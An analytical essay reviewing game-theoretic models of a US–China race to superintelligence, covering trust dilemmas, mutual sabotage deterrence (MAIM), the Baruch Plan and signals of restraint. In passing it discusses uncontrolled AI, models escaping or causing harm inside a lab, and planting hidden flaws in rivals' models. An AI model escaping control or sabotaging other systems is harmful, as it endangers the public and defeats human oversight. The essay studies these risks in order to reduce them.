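Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the two assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's argument: that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to the first state that builds it, and that governments are rational, understand this and put survival first. They work out what would follow if both were true, without defending either, and find three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win the race.

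An AI that could disable China's nuclear weapons would leave China unable to deter the United States, so China might start a war by attacking American data centres before the project could succeed. The United States could escape this danger in only three ways. China might not understand what was coming, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety. Successful Chinese spying would erase the American lead, while security strong enough to prevent it would give China more reason to attack.

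A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a leap would give engineers the least time to check whether their methods of control still worked. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing takes time and money away from safety research, makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research, and encourages secrecy, which weakens public debate about the risks.

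The last danger is that the few people in command of such an AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the police as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was meant to protect. This should worry Washington more than Beijing, since a dictator who expected to be among those in command might see this power as a benefit.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. An advocate of racing could answer that superintelligence, unlike the bomb, would give the United States a decisive advantage,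 but the three dangers follow from that same assumption.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. They assign a value of 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a joint race and 0 to lone restraint. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With these values, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could support a treaty.

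That conclusion depends on the illustrative numbers. A state that feared for its independence might value holding back alone at −8 instead of 0, which would raise the required chance from 11 percent to 53 percent.

Another of their examples shows more clearly what a treaty would have to achieve. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Suppose also that it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction. A government that wants only to survive will then build, accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that this kind of reasoning could lead officials to tolerate double-digit risks. But a treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would reverse the decision,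 even though China might still cheat.

The argument's main weakness is that it covers only states that race out of fear. An ambitious state, or one that shares Mearsheimer's view of safety, may still prefer racing while others hold back to joint restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes the more modest claim that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. An ambitious government could accept this, because it can't use an AI it doesn't control to dominate others.

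### When a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives a condition for how large the danger would have to be to change an ambitious government's mind. All three researchers work at RAND, an American research organisation.

In their model, two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that cuts back on safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

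Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The table gives the average result for one of the countries at two levels of danger.

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating alone (74) beats joint restraint (60), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 30, accelerating alone is worth only 54, so the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The game changes where the cost c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which here is 0.3 × 80, or 24. A country will join in restraint if the shared danger costs it more than it could expect to gain by accelerating alone.

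In the bottom two rows, where the rival accelerates, a country does better by accelerating too, and the difference is 24 in both columns. It would still be 24 if the cost were 1,000, because the country bears that cost either way. A greater danger can therefore give a country reason to hold back only if its rival does too.

A country needs less trust in its rival when the danger is greater. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above 24/c. That threshold is 80 percent when c is 30 and 10 percent when c is 240.

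Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI, with both earning something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, these earnings can matter more than the final prize. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10 percent a round, c is 30, and each country commits itself to one pace until AGI arrives. Restraint then holds only if accelerating alone earns no more than about 0.7 a round above the baseline. If each country can instead punish a breach by accelerating permanently, and AGI is far enough away, restraint can last provided both earn more at the baseline than if both accelerated.

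Neither condition looks easy to meet for AI, which already earns money. A country that develops it faster may well earn more in every round, at least until something goes wrong. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, is more pessimistic about the effect of repetition. Root's model starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, and so does adding new "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

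In RAND's 2025 model, both countries also have to see the same danger. If Washington thinks c is 30 but Beijing thinks it is 10, Beijing will accelerate no matter what Washington does. If Washington knows this, it will accelerate too.

### Four kinds of race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for something that the RAND model leaves out, which is that a careful state might still beat a reckless one. If it did, its caution would have prevented a catastrophe. Their model, published in May, has two states that each either race to superintelligence or pause, and it uses these variables:

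| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The leader's advantage in capability | 0 or 0.22 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty, or how much luck there is in who wins | 0.1 |
| s | The chance that the winner's AI stays under control | 1 after a pause, 0.85 after racing |
| W | The winner's advantage; the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W | 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | varies |

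If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). That is 50 percent when the states are equal and 90 percent when Δ is 0.22. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1−s)/σ), which is about 4.5 here. Between equal states, this turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4.5 to 1, so the racing state wins 82 percent of the time. Each state's payoff is

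P(it wins) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(it loses) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own level of safety and s′ is its rival's. Because the winner takes all in these examples, only the chance of a safe win and the chance of a catastrophe matter. For two equal states they are as follows:

| One state's prospects | Safe win | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50.0% | 0 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
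| It pauses and the rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15.0% |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to a state's chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the chance of a catastrophe. The state should therefore pause too if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (19.5 divided by 12.3). If the rival races, the state adds 24.3 points to its chance of a safe win and only 2.7 points to the chance of a catastrophe by racing too. It should then pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad.

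Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds". Below 1.6, equal states are in Preemption, where both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, the trust dilemma. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

In the world of Trust, when C is 2, a state does better by pausing only if it is at least about 79 percent sure that its rival will pause too. When C is 5, about 20 percent is enough. So two governments that both see a serious danger may still race if they think the danger only slightly outweighs the prize.

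The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. The table shows how high C must be for each state to pause if the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning an even contest:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | Any cost | 1.0 |
| Follower | 3.7 | 16.8 |

The leader gains nothing by racing against a paused follower. It would finish first 98 percent of the time instead of 90, but 15 percent of those finishes would be catastrophes. Even if the follower races, a paused leader still wins two times out of three, and its caution cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to 5. Once C is above about 1.0, the leader therefore pauses whatever the follower does. A joint pause leaves the follower with a 10 percent chance of winning, but racing raises its chance of a safe win to 28 percent. It therefore takes advantage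 of the leader's caution and races until C reaches about 3.7.

A pause in this model preserves the leader's advantage, so the leader has little to lose. The follower will accept a pause only if it fears a catastrophe much more than the leader does. Politicians usually worry instead about persuading the leader to give something up. If China is the follower, its officials would have to be more frightened than the leader's, and so far they have said less than the American companies about losing control of AI.

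Changing the other variables moves the thresholds considerably. If the loser of a safe race kept 30 percent of the prize, equal states would pause together above 0.8 and alone above 5.9. If σ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, making a sprint less likely to decide the race, the thresholds would be 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it, so σ is better described as luck.

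The results also depend on the 15 percent risk. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. The surveys support worry about AI in general, but they don't establish how much risk racing adds. Because safety slows development in the model, a state that takes more risk also gains more speed. Raising the risk to 30 percent therefore makes a joint pause more attractive but a lone pause much less so. Equal states would then pause together if C were above 0.6, but neither would pause alone until C passed 21.

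A more basic problem is that Roussel and colleagues assume a generous reward for pausing. In their model, when two states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with perfect safety, and collects the whole prize. Joint restraint is therefore worth half a safe win to each of two equal states.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model in which nobody builds anything during a joint pause and both sides get zero. At a 10 percent risk of doom, joint restraint is stable only if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 15 percent risk, doom must be at least about 5.7 times as bad, compared with 1.6 times in the model of Roussel and colleagues. A permanent ban is therefore much harder to justify to a selfish state than a delay that ends with somebody getting safe superintelligence.

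In the LessWrong model, the fear of losing doesn't affect whether joint restraint is stable, because nobody loses if both sides pause. It does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will pause. Suppose the risk of doom is 15 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 84 percent sure.

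Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model has only two states, that each moves only once, and that the race ends with the first superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, but the choice of assumptions, such as the favourable definition of a pause, deserves more caution.

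*The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers, treats whether the conditions for a pause exist today as a separate question. The paper it summarizes suggests that these conditions may be closer to being met than people think, because fear of AI has grown. The evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. It also includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Much of the evidence concerns voters and scientists rather than the leaders who would decide on a pause.

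### Slowing down and speeding up again

Real governments can change their minds, and the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), allows for this. Its players can change their speed at any moment and respond to each other. The paper was published in September, after Amodei's call for a slowdown. The players are firms that care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

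Each firm chooses a speed between zero, which is a pause, and one, which is racing. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a steady speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and it may become more likely the further the firm gets ahead of safety research. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

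Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm using the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as that research does. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up. The leader may race on for a time but then waits for the follower if safety research isn't too far behind.

To see when each strategy works, suppose safety research moves at half the speed of racing, α is 40 percent a year and β is 30 percent. Two firms that race together see their profits grow by 10 percent a year, and two that pace together see 5 percent. Racing together is therefore worth an extra 5 points of growth. A firm that slows to the safe pace on its own gives up half its progress, which costs it 20 points. In the simplest version, where the yearly risk is the same at any distance above the safe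 level, these two figures mark the boundaries between three ranges:

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | Both firms race; lasting restraint is not an equilibrium |
| 5 to 20 percent | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 20 percent | Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not |

In general the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The middle range resembles the trust dilemma. Above the upper boundary, a leader at the safe level gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The danger depends only on the most capable AI, so by slowing down the leader can remove that danger until the follower catches up.

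Faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower risks, because it leaves less to gain from racing. If safety research moved at 80 percent of racing speed, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 8 percent. Oddly, so does fiercer rivalry make pacing possible at lower risks. If β were 39 percent, two firms racing together would nearly cancel out each other's gains, and the lower boundary would drop to half a percent. Two states that cared mostly about relative power would likewise gain little from a race in which both kept up.

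Restraint can also come too late. A pause doesn't remove the danger from AI that already exists, so firms far above the safe level would face a long wait, losing growth while still at risk. If they are far enough above that level, they do better to keep racing. A government that waits until the danger is obvious before slowing down may by then have no reason to do so.

Pacing works because a firm that breaks away expects its rival to respond at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can keep each new model hidden for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that secretly raced throughout that time would build a lead before its rival noticed, and would keep it even if the rival then raced too. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which makes breaking away more tempting.

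With the original numbers, and firms that discount future profits by 15 percent a year, pacing can last despite a delay of up to about eight months if the yearly risk is 6 percent, and more than three years if it is 10 percent. If the risk is above the upper boundary, pacing can last whatever the delay. Hidden capabilities therefore do the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the AI-testing non-profit METR, follow their internal progress.

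They assume that a hidden model brings neither profit nor danger until it is released. But a laboratory could use it to speed up its own research, and the model could escape or cause harm inside the company, so secrecy is probably both more tempting and more dangerous than they assume.

The model is also hard to extend from firms to states. Its competition has no end point, and a lead raises a firm's profits but never lets it eliminate the other firm. Fudenberg and Koh therefore leave out the decisive advantage that a government may fear a rival will gain. Their results fit a long competition for wealth and influence better than a race to superintelligence.

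### Why Tan's result is different

In these models a bad enough catastrophe can make a selfish player hold back, at least if it expects its rival to. Tan found that the size of the catastrophe made no difference at all. The disagreement is about whether a state lowers the total risk by its own restraint:

| Effect of a player's own restraint on the risk | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
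|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Removes the added risk | None |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | Cuts it from 12.3% to zero | Cuts it from 15% to 12.3% |
| Fudenberg and Koh, starting at the safe level | Removes it | The leader can remove it for a time; the follower can't |
| Tan | Not in the model | None |

A state deciding whether to race compares what it would gain with the harm it would add, which is the severity of a catastrophe multiplied by how much racing raises its probability. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI if the state doesn't, so racing doesn't raise the probability and the severity doesn't affect the decision. Abraham and colleagues get the same result when the rival accelerates, which is why the difference stayed at 24 in their model however severe the catastrophe was. They reach a more hopeful conclusion only because they also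 consider a rival that holds back.

Roussel and colleagues' model narrowly avoids the cancellation even against a racing rival. The careful state still wins 18 percent of the time, so its restraint cuts the risk by 2.7 points. If σ fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the careful state would win less than 5 percent of the time, and pausing alone would make sense only if a catastrophe were at least 53 times as bad as a safe win is good. In the limit as σ approaches zero, the racing state always wins, so restraint prevents nothing and pausing alone never makes sense, however bad a catastrophe would be. The model then gives the same result as Tan's for a state that expects its rival to race.

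The cancellation would also fail if more than one dangerous AI could exist. Tan's game ends when one player deploys. If both states eventually deployed, and each AI had an independent 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 28 percent. Either state could cut that to 15 percent by staying out, even if the other went ahead. According to the LessWrong post, if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, a joint pause becomes the only equilibrium above a certain level of risk.

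Tan is therefore right about a race that is nearly over, between two equally careless states, in which the first AI decides the whole outcome. A state's restraint can make more difference earlier in a race, and it makes the most difference if that state is ahead. American companies have the most capable models, and Chinese companies can learn from the ones they release, so an American slowdown would probably lower the risk from both countries. A Chinese slowdown alone would do much less for now, because American companies would still be improving the strongest models.

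## The view that restraint must be enforced by force

A penalty for racing while others hold back can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but somebody has to impose it, and a state that has just built superintelligence may not care about sanctions. Some strategists therefore think that only force, or the threat of it, can hold states back. One proposal is for rivals to threaten to wreck each other's projects. Another is for a single state or alliance to get far ahead and then set limits for everyone else.

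### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the case for mutual sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name MAIM plays on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a first strike.

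The argument starts with a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence. The rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI itself threatens everyone if the rival loses control. The first state is in danger either way, so it will try to stop the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting training runs and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. The rival can foresee this, so it doesn't try to build superintelligence.

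Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has finished its AI project, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare acting early in this way to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify.

Deterrence usually requires a clear line, a believable threat to anyone who crosses it, and consequences severe enough to matter. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, applies these conditions to the proposal and concludes that it doesn't yet meet them. The threatening state also has to see what its rival is doing and be able to strike without starting a larger war.

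### Seeing the bid and drawing the line

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique in 2025. They doubted that any government would know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, according to Mazarr's summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance in any year that the rival is making a real bid for superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About two alarms in three would be false, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not making a bid.

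Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence. Frightened states might attack too early even if the practice had no name, and MAIM would at least encourage them to share information. They add that spies already have strong reasons to watch foreign laboratories, most of which have lax security.

MAIM therefore works better if the laboratories stay easy to spy on. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney accepts this implication. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, and should want them to build data centres in remote places where sabotage would kill fewer people. But foreign spies who can enter a laboratory can also steal its model.

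Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. Companies already use AI to help build its successors, so they could approach full automation by small steps. Delaney compares this to slicing a salami. If each new data centre and training run is only slightly larger than the last, China never has an obvious moment to act.

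Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if the process proved faster. They also deny that a red line has to be exact to deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

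The comparison with attacks on a power grid is weaker than it looks, because a vague threshold for retaliation can deter an act that everyone can see, and automating AI research is hard to see. Nobody knows exactly how much damage to the grid would bring retaliation, but everyone would notice a blackout. An AI company could automate the last part of its research without any visible change outside the building.

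### Doing enough damage, but not too much

Mazarr and his colleagues also thought neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less would be enough. The largest data centres are expensive, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney thinks an attacker could also stop an army from trusting a model by planting hidden flaws in it, or by claiming to have done so.

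Even a successful attack might not deter states from racing. The RAND critics pointed out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as a state that gives its project up, so a state might as well try. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. If an attack succeeds with probability *q* and reduces the payoff to 3, the same as for restraint, then racing is worth 4 − *q* on average, which is more than 3 unless the attack is certain to work.

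The result changes if sabotage leaves the state worse off than restraint would have. If a successful attack leaves the state at 1, perhaps because banks and hospitals used the same computers, racing is worth only 4 − 3*q*. Any chance of success above one in three is then enough to deter the state from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on extra losses of this kind in their reply. They argue that a state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection and would face increasingly severe attacks. But the more damage an attack does outside the AI project, the more it looks like an act of war.

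A state that finished its superintelligence before a rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so the threat could stop working just when the rival most needed it. Each side would therefore have reason to strike early on doubtful evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja hope to avoid this with an agreed ladder of responses, starting with mild interference and becoming harsher only if the rival carries on. Each step would warn the rival that it had gone too far. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need attribution, since a state can fear sabotage without knowing who will carry it out.

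That is true of the fear, but it doesn't fit well with the ladder. If Beijing damages a training run to warn Washington, the warning works only if Washington knows that Beijing did it deliberately. But Washington may then feel obliged to retaliate. If it doesn't know, it may blame a software fault or Russia.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole chain, with the United States as the leader:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
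|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |

Delaney puts the chance of all three steps happening at about 25 percent and treats this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by Delaney's own definitions, the delay has already happened at the second step, so the chance of a delay is about 42 percent. The lower figure is the chance that Washington also gives in. The difference, about 17 percentage points, covers cases in which China attacks and the United States keeps going, which are probably the most dangerous.

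### Surviving the race without attacking

Some of the critics would rather make attacks pointless than rely on them. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), lists three ways to protect an AI project from a frightened rival. Its owner can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by offering the rival something, such as access to the technology. Retaliation is hard to threaten against secret sabotage, for the reason Wildeford gives. Mueller also warns that leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as its actual capabilities, so a government might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never possible.

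Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely mainly on making attacks fail. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against any new weapons a rival's AI might produce. The country could then ride out the arrival of AGI, whoever built it first, without an all-out race.

Mazarr's version, called Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal American promise not to attack China's AI projects, ideally matched by a Chinese one. The United States would also collect better intelligence, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and strengthen its infrastructure against terrorists and runaway AI as well as China. Mazarr argues that the superpowers kept the peace in the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, and that MAIM gets this lesson backwards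 by depending on both sides being ready to do so.

Both strategies conflict with MAIM, which requires each side's data centres to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their data centres in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, while Frelinger and Mueller recommend much the same protection to reduce tensions. Who is right depends on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields well ahead of others, so nobody gains mastery at a single moment. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, his expectation is much less likely to hold.

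Neither RAND strategy would do much to slow AI, and Frelinger and Mueller say theirs isn't meant to. They deal with the danger that states will fight over AI, but leave states free to build an AI that nobody can control.

Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that a faster race could be safer if it were also more open, because governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long period of uncertainty before AGI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. A fast race would shorten the period that worries Kreps, but it would be calmer only without secrecy, and rivals in a hurry have little reason to be open.

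Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest enforcing rules through trade. They think ordinary arms control won't work for AI, because inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be visibly different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Members could shut violators out of valuable markets. That threat is more believable than the threat of a missile strike, but it works only on a state that still needs the markets.

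### Winning first: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the American plan for controlling them. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the rest. The permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, would lose their veto over punishing violators. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

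Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and then discuss how to check compliance. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition stopped it from going further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

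The order of the steps mattered because whoever moved first would be exposed until the other side finished. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have let inspectors in and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Suppose a completed deal was worth 3 to Moscow, building a bomb was worth 1, and opening up before Washington stopped halfway was worth −5. Moscow should then have accepted only if it was more than 75 percent sure that Washington would finish. Gromyko's proposed order would have put Washington in the same position.

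Smaller steps might have helped. If the two sides had taken turns giving up a little, so that the payoff for being cheated was only −1, 50 percent confidence would have been enough. But some of the American advantage could not be given up in small steps. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the last one was gone, and Soviet scientists would have had to stop trying to learn. A state that deleted its most powerful AI would likewise still have the people who had built it.

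A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had no intention of depending on American goodwill. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report behind the plan, thought that Baruch's punishment clauses added nothing and would make the Soviet Union refuse. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could punish it only by going to war, whatever the voting rules were.

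The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among those willing to risk war to secure restraint. He argued in 1946 that the West should press Moscow to accept international control of the bomb while only the West had it, but the United States never tried this.

### Winning first with AI

A modern advocate can reply that Baruch made his offer from too weak a position, since Moscow could refuse and catch up. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal only once refusing would be pointless. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), described a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. He hoped that even hostile governments would eventually prefer accepting the offer to being left out.

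*2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Amodei's company, Anthropic, turns this view into a policy programme. It compares a 2028 in which American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing with one in which the two countries are about level. Anthropic says that a close race would push firms on both sides to release models without proper testing and make governments afraid to regulate, while a large lead would give democracies time to set the rules and more influence over Beijing.

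The paper recommends withholding computing power from China and does not propose any attack. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It says Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three practices and to promote American AI overseas. The Commerce Department's November rules on overseas data centres meet part of that request.

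Anthropic would make money from this programme. Chinese firms sell cheaper models that compete with its own, and in the future it prefers, they hardly compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies. Tighter rules on distillation would protect its main product. The company may still be right about the chips, but its financial interest is a reason to be more careful with its claim that American leadership and world safety require the same policies.

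A country with a lead could show some restraint without falling behind. If American developers observed the longest wait that Amodei proposed in November, 90 days, and Chinese companies didn't, a 12-month lead would cover about four such delays, but a three-month lead would be gone after one. The paper from May describes a lead that keeps growing, but it doesn't specify how large the lead must be before the leader can slow down, or what the leader would offer Beijing in return for accepting limits.

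### How a bid for dominance can backfire

In response to Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman argued that a lead large enough to impose limits on China would also be large enough to frighten it. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same objection. They say that other states could regard an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence as an act of war, and that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

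Suppose that fighting now would do the follower 30 units of harm and that losing its independence later would do it 100. The follower does better to attack if it thinks the leader is more than 30 percent likely to take its independence away. Even a leader that sincerely intends peace can be attacked, because the follower acts on its own estimate. If war seems too dangerous, the follower can race harder instead, as China is doing by building its own chips.

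Delaney gives two reasons why China might do neither. It may expect to copy each American advance quickly enough to prevent a decisive lead. Even a dominant United States might also decide that overthrowing the Chinese government was not worth it, especially if a few Chinese nuclear weapons survived. Both reasons weaken as the American lead grows, and a large lead is the aim of the strategy of winning first.

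### Whether a leader can prove that it won't abuse its lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for a way out of this problem by asking how the United States could convince others that it would leave them their independence even if it gained a decisive advantage. This kind of restraint concerns how the United States would use AI, and needn't limit its development.

Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A country that keeps its word while others can punish it may break it once they can't. Realists also worry about a leader's successors, but even leaders who stay in office may want more once they can get it.

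Patell and Guest adapt a standard model of signalling between states to show which promises could work. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating its rival, a peaceful leader would gain nothing, and either kind would lose 30 in a war now. The leader might try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice, such as scrapping part of its arsenal. A peaceful leader would give up as much as 30 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because it would also keep its chance to dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful one would, so the rival can't tell from the gesture which kind of leader it faces.

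A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise works differently. If breaking it costs at least 100, even an aggressive leader has nothing to gain. The rival still can't tell which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The difficulty is finding a penalty that large for a state that nobody else can resist. Patell and Guest consider a range of measures:

| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Main reason for doubt |
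|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Breaking a promise would damage the leader's reputation | A dominant state may no longer need one |
| Cautious people in senior posts | Their records suggest how they would act | They can be replaced or change their minds |
| More power for Congress over the use of force | A president would find a surprise attack harder to launch | Congress might approve of an attack that favoured the United States |
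| AI trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | It would refuse to help with conquest | Users can often get round such training, and the owner can undo it |
| Computer chips kept in another country | The host could seize or destroy them | The leader might take them back by force |
| Weapons that work only in defence | The leader couldn't use them to strike first | It might fool them or secretly build others |
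| Automatic shutdown of key systems after a first strike | An attack would damage the attacker | An enemy might trigger it with false evidence |

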